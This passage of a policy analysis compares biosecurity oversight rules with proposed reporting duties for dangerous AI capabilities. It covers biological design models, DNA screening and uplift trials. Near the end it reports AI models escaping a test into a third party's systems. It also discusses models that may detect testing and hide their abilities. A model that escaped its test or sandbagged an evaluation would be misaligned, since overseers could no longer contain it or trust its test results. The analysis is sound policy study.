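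AI regulators could also copy the two-stage incident report. A company would send a short notice at once and a standard form within a week, saying which model was involved, what it did, who had access and whether the danger had ended. Anthropic's August visa applications were at least five weeks old when it reported them, so even the one-week deadline would have made a difference. The Dugway case suggests that the form should also cover safeguard failures, even those that caused no harm.

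Published totals would help outsiders see whether AI companies are reporting more, but a total from six companies might let readers guess whose incident it was, whereas a total from 230 laboratories reveals little about any one of them. That may not matter much, because it is publicly known which companies have frontier models, while biologists have good reason to conceal where anthrax is kept. An AI regulator could probably name the company and withhold only details that would help an attacker.

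None of this would produce reports of dangerous capabilities, because an AI incident form, like the Select Agent Program's form, would cover only things that had already gone wrong.

#### Can model weights go on a list?

Controls on pathogens work because inspectors can find the pathogens. Model weights are similar in some ways, since they are files on particular computers and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Nevo and colleagues (2024), in a report for the research organization RAND, identified 38 ways an attacker might obtain weights and proposed five levels of security, much as the Select Agent Program sets higher standards for its top tier, which includes plague. Weights are in one respect easier to control than most pathogens, because they cannot be collected from nature, as anthrax can from soil.

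The US government has tried treating model weights as a controlled item. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration announced in May, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the controls. The rule shows that lawyers can define weights as a controlled item, but it was not in force long enough to test whether officials could police them.

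The main objection is that copying a file leaves the original in place, so a thief can take the weights without leaving a gap in the inventory, and perhaps without entering the building. Pathogens have a milder form of this problem, since a scientist could take a trace of bacteria from a vial and grow more without changing the number of vials. The Select Agent Program therefore controls people and rooms as well as counting samples. AI companies could likewise record every copy of the weights and limit who can make one, but they have to run the model on thousands of chips, often in several data centers, which gives an intruder more places to try.

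A list of named AI models would also go out of date quickly, unlike a list of pathogens such as plague, which has been dangerous for centuries. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and the last revision of the select agent list took almost five years. A regulator would have to list models automatically when they crossed a threshold for computing power or tested capability, then remove them when equivalent models became freely available.

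The program's exclusion of weakened strains is a poor guide to which AI models such a list could leave out. A laboratory can ask the program to exclude a strain that no longer causes serious disease. A developer might make the same request for a model trained to refuse dangerous questions, but someone who stole the weights could undo that training, so the regulator should judge the weights by what they can do without it.

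Control also has limits that good security can't remove. A rival may train an equally capable model independently, or train one on the first model's answers. Once a model's weights are published, registering every copy is hopeless, and a ban on publication might face a constitutional challenge, since American courts have treated some computer code as protected speech. The comparison works best for a model still on its developer's servers. For such a model, a government could reasonably require approved sites, checks on the people who can copy the weights, a record of every transfer and immediate notice of theft.

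## AI models for biology: where the two systems meet

Some AI models are trained on protein and genome sequences instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them to design enzymes, drugs and even complete viral genomes, then order the DNA and test the design in a laboratory. In practice, the biological rules and the AI rules have little effect on this software until somebody tries to turn a design into physical material, even though both might seem to cover it.

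AI models can already design viruses that work. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, used genome models called Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design viruses that attack bacteria. Sixteen of the designs infected and killed E. coli, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* notes that such viruses do not infect people and that these were more than 90% similar to known ones, but they were new to science.

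Suppose an American university team trains a similar model with federal money. It designs a more dangerous animal virus on a computer, orders the DNA and makes the virus. Different rules apply at each step:

| Step | Biological rules | AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | No funding ban, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved | None, unless the model is far larger than today's biological models |
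| Designing the virus on a computer | No funding ban, with the same exception | No duty to report the design |
| Ordering the DNA | Screening, which the team's federal funding makes compulsory | None |
| Making the virus | The July 2026 policy, plus the Select Agent rules if the virus is listed | None |

The AI rules don't cover Evo 2 because they mostly depend on computing power, and it took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fiftieth of California's threshold. Biological models can be powerful at a much smaller size than chatbots because they learn from narrow, specialized data. President Biden's revoked order set a lower threshold for them of 10²³ operations. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues note that developers had passed that threshold with genome models by early 2025, and that the European AI Act excludes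 models used only for scientific research.

### Computational research in the 2024 and 2026 policies

Biologists call research done entirely by computation *in silico* research. In the 2024 policy, officials recommended but did not require oversight of computational models that could help someone design a new biological agent or an enhanced pandemic pathogen. They also asked for voluntary guidance on such work, which led to a workshop in April 2025, according to the National Academies' *Navigating the Benefits and Risks of Publishing Studies of In Silico Modeling* (2025). The National Academies thought guidance was needed because existing policies focused on laboratory work and gave little help in judging computational studies. The workshop's proceedings, the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), already describe the 2024 policy as rescinded.

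The July 2026 policy bans purely computational research, including software that designs new forms of biological agents, only if an entity of concern is involved. Otherwise, the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that came out of computational work, if doing so would count as dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The university team could therefore use federal money to design its virus, but a request for money to make it would face outside review or refusal.

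The U.S. Government includes bioinformatics in its definition of life-sciences research, so a team that works only on computers probably still has to assess its project and sign an attestation under the policy. The team must consider "informational" risks as well as biological ones. Its university is also supposed to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, which might include a dangerous design, but the policy contains no guidance on how to recognize one.

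There are good reasons to treat a design more leniently than a virus. A file cannot infect a technician, many computer designs fail in the laboratory, and a ban on designing biological agents could stop useful work on vaccines. The administration also wants more AI in biology. Biotechnology is a priority of its Genesis Mission, a program to speed up research with AI, according to Nextgov.

The exemption is still hard to reconcile with the policy's inclusion of information hazards among the serious consequences. A detailed design for a more transmissible virus would be such a hazard whether or not its designers meant to make the virus. Once they published it, a privately funded laboratory could make the virus without breaking the policy. The exception for entities of concern doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on who takes part rather than on what the software can do.

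The policy instructs the White House science office, OSTP, to convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. In July, Nextgov reported the group only as a plan. The policy sets no date for the group to meet, names no members and doesn't require it to publish anything, so it could work without outsiders knowing. OSTP must review the policy at least every four years and could use the group's findings then. But Evo 2 came out only about a year after Evo 1, so the group will be of little use if officials wait for a scheduled review to act on its findings.

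### Naming the dangerous capabilities in advance

Pannu and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on which capabilities of biological models deserve concern before anyone finds them in a particular model. For each category of dangerous research in the 2024 policy, they gave examples of a matching AI capability. When they wrote, scientists had fully demonstrated only one of the examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity. Others existed only in computer studies or were still in development.

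They would define these capabilities without naming pathogens, for much the same reasons that officials later dropped the list of agents. They would also test first for capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, because a toxin can kill many people but does not spread from person to person.

The next step is to turn each capability into a test that suits the type of model. The developer sets a threshold score in advance and decides what it will do if the model reaches that score. For example, it might give access only to approved users, remove dangerous information from the model or ask a government to weigh the risks and benefits. The developer then runs the test before releasing the model.

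More than 100 people, many of them academics who build these models, have signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release. But the commitment doesn't define a dangerous capability or specify a test for one. Pannu and colleagues, two of whom signed it, found no published third-party biosecurity assessment of any model trained on biological sequences or structures. Academic developers usually expect to publish their code and weights, so a test after release would come too late to restrict access.

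#### Can anyone measure them?

Tests designed for chatbots are of limited use for biological models, because many of these models take sequences as input and produce sequences as output. The chatbot tests include asking questions and running trials to see whether the chatbot helps novices in a laboratory.

Researchers can test some capabilities against answers that already exist. The evaluation of Evo 2 reused ProteinGym, a benchmark of how well a model predicts the effects of changes to proteins, so the testers did not have to make anything new. Researchers can also compare a model's forecasts about a virus with variants that have since appeared in nature, and they can test whether a model's designs would get past DNA screening by checking whether the screening software flags them.

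Transmissibility is much harder to measure. To be sure that a designed virus spreads more easily, someone would have to make and test it, which is the kind of experiment the government has just stopped funding. Measurement is therefore weakest for the pandemic-related capabilities that Pannu and colleagues most want tested.

A proxy test measures a dangerous ability through a harmless task that calls for the same ability, and the US government has asked researchers to develop such tests. The viruses that attack E. coli are an informal example, since they show that a model can write a working viral genome without anyone having to make a virus that infects people. But success with viruses that infect bacteria may be a poor guide to success with those that infect people, particularly if the developer left dangerous data out of the training, as Evo 2's developers did. A low score might then reflect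 the missing data, which somebody else could add later.

Proxy tests are probably good enough to decide which models need a closer look. They could justify a confidential report or a delayed release, but a government would need stronger evidence to ban a model.

Some researchers doubt that the danger is close. A review by the computer scientist Sara Hooker and colleagues found that studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative or weak in their methods. It concluded that neither the chatbots nor the biological tools then available posed an immediate risk. Both have improved since, but the review's criticism of the methods supports the case for standard tests. As Pannu and colleagues point out, it would be very informative to learn that most biological models cannot do any of these things.

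In the autumn of 2026, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, the Hindustan Times reports. Google DeepMind will look to provide access to its Gemini and specialized science models. Because up to two-thirds of the lab's money could come from AI companies, it will need firm rules about who decides what it tests and publishes.

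### The Microsoft-led study of DNA screening

Most of the capabilities that Pannu and colleagues describe have no standard test, but one group of researchers found a dangerous capability, reported it privately and helped to fix the problem before publishing. The finding concerned screening by companies that make DNA to order. Most of these companies compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack, 2026) explains this process from a manufacturer's point of view. Screening works less well if somebody can use AI to redesign a dangerous protein so that it no longer resembles the original but might still do the same thing.

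In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that he worked with Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and the protein designer David Baker to generate altered sequences for a well-known toxin. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all of the sequences passed the companies' screening.

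Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, brought the researchers' paper to the workshop and told them they probably shouldn't distribute it. The White House knew about the finding within weeks, but only because McKelvey attended the workshop, since no law required Microsoft to tell him or anyone else.

The researchers kept the details confidential and brought in DNA manufacturers and the makers of screening software. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the larger study that followed. The team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and the screening tools did not catch them consistently, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. *The Paraphrase Project*, a summary on Horvitz's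 website, describes the work as both a stress test and a repair, because the team also developed patches for the software.

In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon's report on the study for the engineering site GlobalSpec. Science published the paper on 2 October 2025, about two years after the workshop and after the companies had deployed the updates.

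These figures measure how well the software recognizes suspicious sequences, not how many weapons it would stop. The variants were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked as proteins, and some of the 3% may be harmless. The test also covered variants of proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting which entirely new proteins could cause harm is a significant challenge for the future.

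Several of the paper's authors worked for companies that make DNA or screening software. They knew the products well enough to repair them quickly, but they also evaluated their own repairs. Independent researchers would need the underlying data to check the result.

#### Access by tier

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, controls access to those data. Horvitz described the arrangement in a post for Microsoft when the paper came out. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the software that would be most useful to an attacker. Applicants must state who they are, where they work and how they plan to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

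The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material more widely once the danger has passed, and another organization can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for it. The journal Science accepted the arrangement, so readers can see the findings without getting everything needed to repeat the work. American officials had wanted a similar arrangement for the 2012 bird-flu papers but had no organization ready to decide who should receive the details.

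One weakness is that critics who want to check the paper must apply to IBBIS, which has an interest in the result because one of its employees, Tessa Alexanian, helped write it. It would help to let applicants appeal refusals to an outside body and to publish the number of applications and approvals.

#### How far the example goes

The Microsoft case shows that someone who finds a dangerous capability can warn defenders and officials before anyone uses it. The case resembles the disclosure scheme that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, except that the researchers had to do the coordinator's job themselves. McKelvey's advice took effect because the researchers chose to follow it.

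It was an unusually easy case, though. The defenders were a small group of companies that could reduce the danger with a software update. Horvitz's team apparently had no product launch that the finding might delay, whereas a developer reporting on its own new model usually does. The update left the AI design tools as capable as before. Nobody could have withdrawn the many that are open source, so the defenders had to improve the screening instead.

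### Who has to screen DNA orders

A better screening tool is useful only if companies run it. In April 2024, OSTP required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that followed its screening framework, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. Suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The standard of 13 October 2026 cut the stretches to 50 nucleotides and changed the test from resemblance to function. The Microsoft study shows why the change to function matters, since AI can alter a sequence's appearance much more easily than people can update a list to match.

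President Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace this framework, and they missed the deadline. In June 2026, more than 400 days after the order, Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator from Georgia, asked OSTP what had happened. The October standard then took effect and lasted just over three weeks.

On 5 November the White House replaced it with a new policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the main terms. NTI founded IBBIS and campaigns for compulsory screening.

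Recipients of federal life-sciences money must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years. They can use only screening systems that the standards agency, NIST, has verified. NIST will also test the systems by attacking them, so a supplier's own assurance is no longer enough. Screening systems must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

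The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screening system has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Buyers who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) relays reactions that the journal Science collected. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, though he considered some of its terms vague and its minimum length a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover the many synthesizers already in use. She also wanted more money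 for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

The largest gap is that companies and individuals without federal funding can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gammack calls the existing industry arrangement "largely an honor system" and complains that providers who skip the checks may win the order. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the screening requirement to the whole market. NTI wants the final law to also require NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

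The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The requirement would suit AI companies, since DNA companies would do most of the checking. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed too, and they are right that their industry is a good place for a control. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call DNA synthesis a "key choke point" in protein engineering with AI. A check there applies to designs from every model, including models whose weights anyone can download.

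### Bringing AI into dual-use policy

Screening catches a dangerous design only when somebody orders the DNA. Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey argue in Nature that DURC policies should reflect the risks of new technologies, including AI, while acknowledging the benefits of genetically modifying viruses. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* quotes their proposal. The United States dropped DURC as a policy category in July, so their argument now applies to the replacement policy there.

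American officials could follow this advice without banning computational research. They could require a federally funded team to send a confidential notice if its software produces a design that experts would expect to have one of the seven listed outcomes and do serious harm. The team could keep working but would wait for a reply before publishing the details. Many notices would concern designs that would never work, so the form would have to be short and the reply quick. Someone would also have to read the notices. OSTP's monitoring group is the obvious candidate, but so far it has been asked only to watch the field.

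## Where the comparison fails, tested on one AI finding

In this hypothetical case, a large AI developer in California, which also operates in New York, has a new model that only its own staff can use. On day 0, a Monday in February 2027, the company's testers find that the model has crossed the company's own threshold for help with biological weapons. Volunteers with little training who used the model wrote far better plans for a dangerous project than volunteers who had only a search engine. Nobody has misused or stolen the model, and the company takes no federal research money.

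The table checks this finding against five sets of rules, treating the 2014 dual-use policy as if it were still in force. The last column shows when a notice would have been due if officials had written each rule to cover findings like this one.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Recipient | By what day | Due date if the rule covered the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 dual-use policy | No: no listed agent and no federal grant | Nobody | None | Internal committee at once; funder within 30 days of the committee's review |
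| 2026 high-risk research policy | No: no federal money and no work with a biological agent | Nobody | None | Company official, committee and funder by day 1 |
| Select Agent rules | No: no listed pathogen or toxin on the premises | Nobody | None | Regulator at once; full form by day 7 |
| California SB 53 | Incident duty: no. Summary of internal-use risk: probably | Office of Emergency Services | About day 90 at the latest, unless the company has set another schedule | Day 15 |
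| New York RAISE Act | Probably not: a test result is not a safety incident | Nobody | None | Day 3 |

Only California would probably hear anything, and it might wait three months for a summary that plays the finding down.

Even if the company had a federal grant for protein design, its chatbot test would not count as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research under the 2026 policy. The company would have to evaluate all its life-sciences research, including work it paid for itself, but the DGOF definition covers only research with a biological agent, and a chatbot test involves none. The policy would become relevant if the company tried to confirm the result by having someone work on a real pathogen.

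The biological rules do better in the last column. Their deadlines would suit the case well, and the 2026 policy would lead to a notice within a day. But officials can't simply extend those rules to AI, because the two fields differ in several ways that affect whether a reporting duty would work.

### Private money

A scientist who broke the dual-use policies could lose her grants, but the developer has no grants, so that penalty would not affect it. The U.S. Government acknowledges in the 2026 policy that it would need a further statute to stop DGOF research at every American organization. For now, an interagency working group will consider regulation, legislation and other options for privately funded research. Rules enforced through grants would miss nearly the whole frontier AI industry, whereas in biology they miss some laboratories.

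Officials have other ways to pressure a private company. The 2026 policy "strongly" encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future funding and contracts. AI developers sell to the government, so a similar warning might influence them. O'Brien and colleagues, whose disclosure scheme would send capability reports to a central coordinator, point to companies that rent out computing power, which could keep records, check compliance and help enforce the rules. Their role would be somewhat like that of DNA suppliers in biology now.

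The government also took a blunter step on 12 June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the decision and restored both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with officials. The episode is strong evidence that the government has some power over privately funded AI companies.

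But officials can't stop a model they have never heard of. The threat of losing contracts is also weak if an agency needs the product more than the company needs the sale. So the funding rules fail as a legal mechanism for AI, and a reporting duty would need a statute. The Select Agent Program is a better legal model because Congress imposed its duties directly on private laboratories, and California and New York have already done the same to AI companies. Lawmakers could still borrow the dual-use policies' deadlines and list of people to notify, since neither depends on a grant.

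### Plans and results

Biological reviewers usually see a proposal before anyone does the experiment. The developer also had a plan, to train a more capable model, but nobody could have listed in advance every ability the model would have. The risk mitigation plan in the 2026 policy depends on a team being able to identify the experiment that might go wrong and change it, but a training run seldom has one step that the company could remove to prevent a particular ability.

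This difference is easy to exaggerate. Training a large model takes weeks or months, and developers can test unfinished versions along the way. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a biological test of a pre-launch version of the model. A company also knows how its last model performed, and if that model fell just short of the threshold, nobody should be surprised when the next one crosses it.

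Reviewers could therefore examine some decisions before training begins, such as which biological data the company will leave out and when it will test. But if they tried to approve or reject a model's future abilities the way NIH approves or rejects an experiment, they would mostly be guessing. It makes more sense to agree in advance on what the company will do if a test gives a particular result. EcoHealth's grant terms did this, though badly, for its altered viruses.

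The most important such term for the hypothetical company would have been a rule against routine internal use of the model until the biological tests were complete. Its staff were already using the model on day 0, so anyone among them who wanted to misuse it could have started before the testers knew there was a problem. The rule would have closed that gap, though it would have caused some delay.

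### How would anyone know the model is dangerous?

If the developer tells federal officials on day 1, the officials will want to know whether the model would really help somebody make a weapon. The most careful attempt to answer that question for earlier models suggests that they would wait a long time for an answer.

#### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete laboratory tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers. The staff assessing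 the results did not know who had used AI.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. This offers little reassurance because so few people finished. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

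The AI group did better on other measures. In that group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a higher share of the AI group completed the step. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

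Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, which is believable because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. Hong and colleagues also suggest that novices struggle to recognize a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. If so, a trained biologist might gain more from the same model than these participants did, and the trial could not have detected that.

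#### Two ways to read the same models

Tests on computers had produced much more alarming results. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reports that o3, an OpenAI model available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test in which models carry out multi-step biology tasks with software tools, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. A developer would have reported a dangerous capability if it relied on such scores, but not if it relied on the trial's main result.

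A later study, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), further complicated the trial's result. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, reviewed the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a task that began with choosing the right materials, which participants could do entirely at a computer. The original records listed 56 people as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task, so most of them seemed to have failed for lack of practical skill.

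The notebooks showed that many participants had asked for a mixture of right and wrong materials, which the trial had counted as correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked. Since 12 succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This weakens the idea that the need for practical skill will stop bad actors who have good software. Better advice might not have doubled the number of successes, though, because the 29 people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, and some of the others would have failed later anyway. Another trial would be needed to show whether novices do better with newer models.

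Experts disagreed before any of these results came out. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial doesn't refute their argument, because a determined person with more time, money or training differs from an undergraduate with eight weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

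#### What companies do in practice

A company preparing to release a model will usually run a smaller study. Reflection gave ten people Beam and ten people Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model, then compared their written plans for reconstructing a virus. Nobody worked in a laboratory, and Reflection acknowledges that one submission could substantially change a group's average. Reflection treated the result as one piece of evidence among several.

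The choice of comparison also affects what counts as a danger. Reflection asked how much risk Beam would add to a world that already had Kimi K3, which is a sensible question before a release. But if every company compares its model with the latest rival, each new model may seem to add very little while the help available to a weapon-maker keeps growing. An official who wants to track that growth needs a fixed comparison, such as a search engine or a particular model from 2025.

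O'Brien and colleagues assume in their proposal that evaluation techniques exist and will improve. The novice trial suggests that this is a large assumption. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, the results came out 180 days later, and the study of the notebooks followed in November 2026, by which time the companies had replaced the models.

Biologists face a similar difficulty. EcoHealth and NIH argued over what a virus count meant, and NSABB's members split 12 to 6 after reading the same manuscript. Biology oversight has usually dealt with this by requiring notice of a suspicion, as the 2026 policy does for work that "may meet" the DGOF definition. The same standard would work for the developer, whose testers already suspect a danger on day 0. Officials should demand stronger evidence before they ban a model, but weak measurement is not a good reason for the developer to withhold the result.

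### Ninety days against four months

Under the 2026 policy, the review body has 90 days, where practicable, to advise on a risky project, and the project normally waits for that advice. AI developers elsewhere would keep working while officials reviewed the hypothetical model, and some of those developers publish their models' weights.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025. It averaged eight points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, a gap Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

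Suppose the company releases its model on day 60. If the average holds, an open-weight model of similar general ability appears around day 180. A 90-day review that starts with a notice on day 1 ends on day 91, which leaves about three months to prepare before then. If officials learn of the finding only from the Californian summary on day 90, the review ends on day 180, at about the time the open-weight model appears.

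These dates are rough. Epoch's figure is an average for general ability, and open models may take longer to catch up in a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture in September, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. Neither figure measures how far open models lag in their ability to help with biological weapons. An open model could match a closed model's general score and still do worse on questions about viruses, especially if its developer left dangerous data out of its training.

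Dangerous results spread in biology too, and the two bird-flu teams reached theirs within months of each other. But readers still need skill to use a scientific paper, whereas an open-weight model supplies some of that skill to anyone who downloads it. American officials also can't order foreign companies to report, and several of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

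Reporting seems worthwhile even if a similar model will soon be available to everyone, because officials need time to prepare for a capability they can't contain. O’Brien and colleagues make this argument with an imagined improvement to an open-source biological design tool. Governments could not recall the tool, but reports would let them follow its progress and develop countermeasures gradually. A few months' notice is not enough to make a new vaccine and get it to everyone, but it may be enough to tighten DNA screening or start stockpiling.

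Officials could still use a 90-day review to advise on one company's release, but it is far too slow for first alerting them to a danger. The 24-hour notice is the part of the biological policy that fits AI, with the longer review afterward.

### One model, many uses

An NIH reviewer can ask what a project is for, and the 2026 definition of DGOF research depends on what the research seeks, achieves or substantially risks. A general-purpose model has no research aim until somebody types a request. The hypothetical company's staff use their model to write software, summarize contracts and plan experiments, and its eventual customers will use it for thousands of other things. The same answer about a virus might help a vaccine maker or a murderer, and nobody could review each request as if it were a grant proposal.

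A refusal also affects more people when it applies to an AI model. If NIH rejects a project, one team loses its funding, but if officials withdraw a model, everyone who depends on it loses access, including people who never ask about biology. Users of Fable 5 lost access for 18 days in June because of what Anthropic described as a narrow jailbreak. A government that can only allow or forbid a whole model will be tempted either to ignore a serious danger or to shut down much harmless work.

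O'Brien and colleagues would avoid some of this by having companies report a specific ability, such as greatly reducing the expertise needed to make a biological weapon. The report could lead to limits on that ability alone. Biology has a partial precedent in the Select Agent Program, which registers a laboratory for its general work and requires separate approval for a few kinds of experiment. A regulator could likewise let a company keep using its model for software while restricting the model's answers on dangerous pathogens to approved staff.

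That approach requires a clear definition of the ability, and the people O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. The researchers expect that vague definitions would lead some companies to report almost everything to avoid liability, and the recipients would struggle to find the serious cases, as has happened with American reports of child sexual abuse material. They expect other companies to stay silent for fear that their reports would fall outside any legal protection.

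Experiment-by-experiment review therefore doesn't transfer to general-purpose models, but reviewing one capability at a time could, provided the government begins with a short list. In the worked case, the developer has already written much of the definition, since it set the threshold that its model crossed. A shared definition would let officials compare the developer's finding with other companies' results.

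### Models that act during the test

Unlike a virus that escapes from a laboratory, an AI model can work out how to escape. OpenAI's models got out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems while pursuing the task OpenAI had given them. A test for a dangerous ability can therefore be the first time a model uses that ability on a third party.

Biological tests may come to involve similar risks. *ABC-Bench* gave an OpenAI model, o4-mini, access to a laboratory robot. The model wrote instructions for routine genetic work, and the robot carried them out successfully. This is useful for research, but it also suggests that a lack of manual skill will be less of an obstacle for people who can use such equipment.

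The hypothetical company could still learn from biologists, who decide what containment an experiment needs before they start and plan for equipment failures and human error. It could first test its model without internet access, laboratory equipment or the ability to place orders. It could also record everything the model does and give someone outside the test team the authority to stop the test. These precautions would make some tests less realistic, so the company might have to add tools gradually.

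Containing a model does not make its test results trustworthy. O'Brien and colleagues include deception and situational awareness among the abilities that deserve attention. A model with situational awareness may be able to tell that it is being tested, and it could then behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Reviewers of biological research have had to worry about dishonest scientists and poor measurements, but never about a specimen that might hide what it can do during a test.

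A model that hides its ability would get a falsely low score. This is a lesser concern for the finding on day 0, where the model scored high, but a serious one for the audits of negative findings that a regulator might copy from the 2026 policy. An auditor who only repeats the company's test could get the same misleading result. The auditor would also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use, and perhaps a version of the model with extra training to bring out its full ability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies also share evidence of a model's propensity to cause extreme harm, which a test of ability alone would miss.

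### Who receives the report?

A university scientist with a worrying result knows which agency to tell because her grant names it. The hypothetical company might send its finding to the Commerce Department's AI center, the intelligence agencies, the health department or the White House. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that government and industry have no established mechanism for sharing information about biological risks from AI. They are better prepared for cyberattacks, which are frequent.

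In her view, existing organizations also lack the classified computer systems, legal authority and staff with security clearances needed to compare a company's finding with secret intelligence. That comparison would be valuable because the company knows what its model can do, while the government may know whether anyone is trying to obtain the kind of weapon the model could help with.

The company might have good reasons to keep quiet even if it found the right office. Hersman warns that sending sensitive weapons-related findings can breach export-control law and expose a developer to civil or criminal penalties, so its lawyers may consider silence safer. Companies that pool information also risk breaching competition law. After the shutdown in June, which Hersman calls "seemingly punitive and arbitrary", a developer could reasonably fear losing the whole model if it reported one dangerous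 ability.

A government may also want the capability for itself. According to Hersman, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 recognized that national-security agencies should adopt advanced AI faster while securing AI systems and defending against AI-enabled threats. Those aims can conflict when a company reports that its model is exceptionally good at breaking into computers. Governments should be much less tempted in the worked case, because an international treaty bans biological weapons. But officials might still classify a finding to protect an intelligence operation when hospitals or DNA suppliers needed a warning.

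Hersman proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where government and industry staff with security clearances would exchange findings and intelligence, starting with biological risks. It would stay separate from foreign intelligence collection and domestic law enforcement. Firewalls would stop regulators from using shared information to punish a company, and legal protections would cover companies that report in good faith. She expects practical difficulties because clearances take a long time and are normally limited to American citizens, which would exclude some of the people who know the models best.

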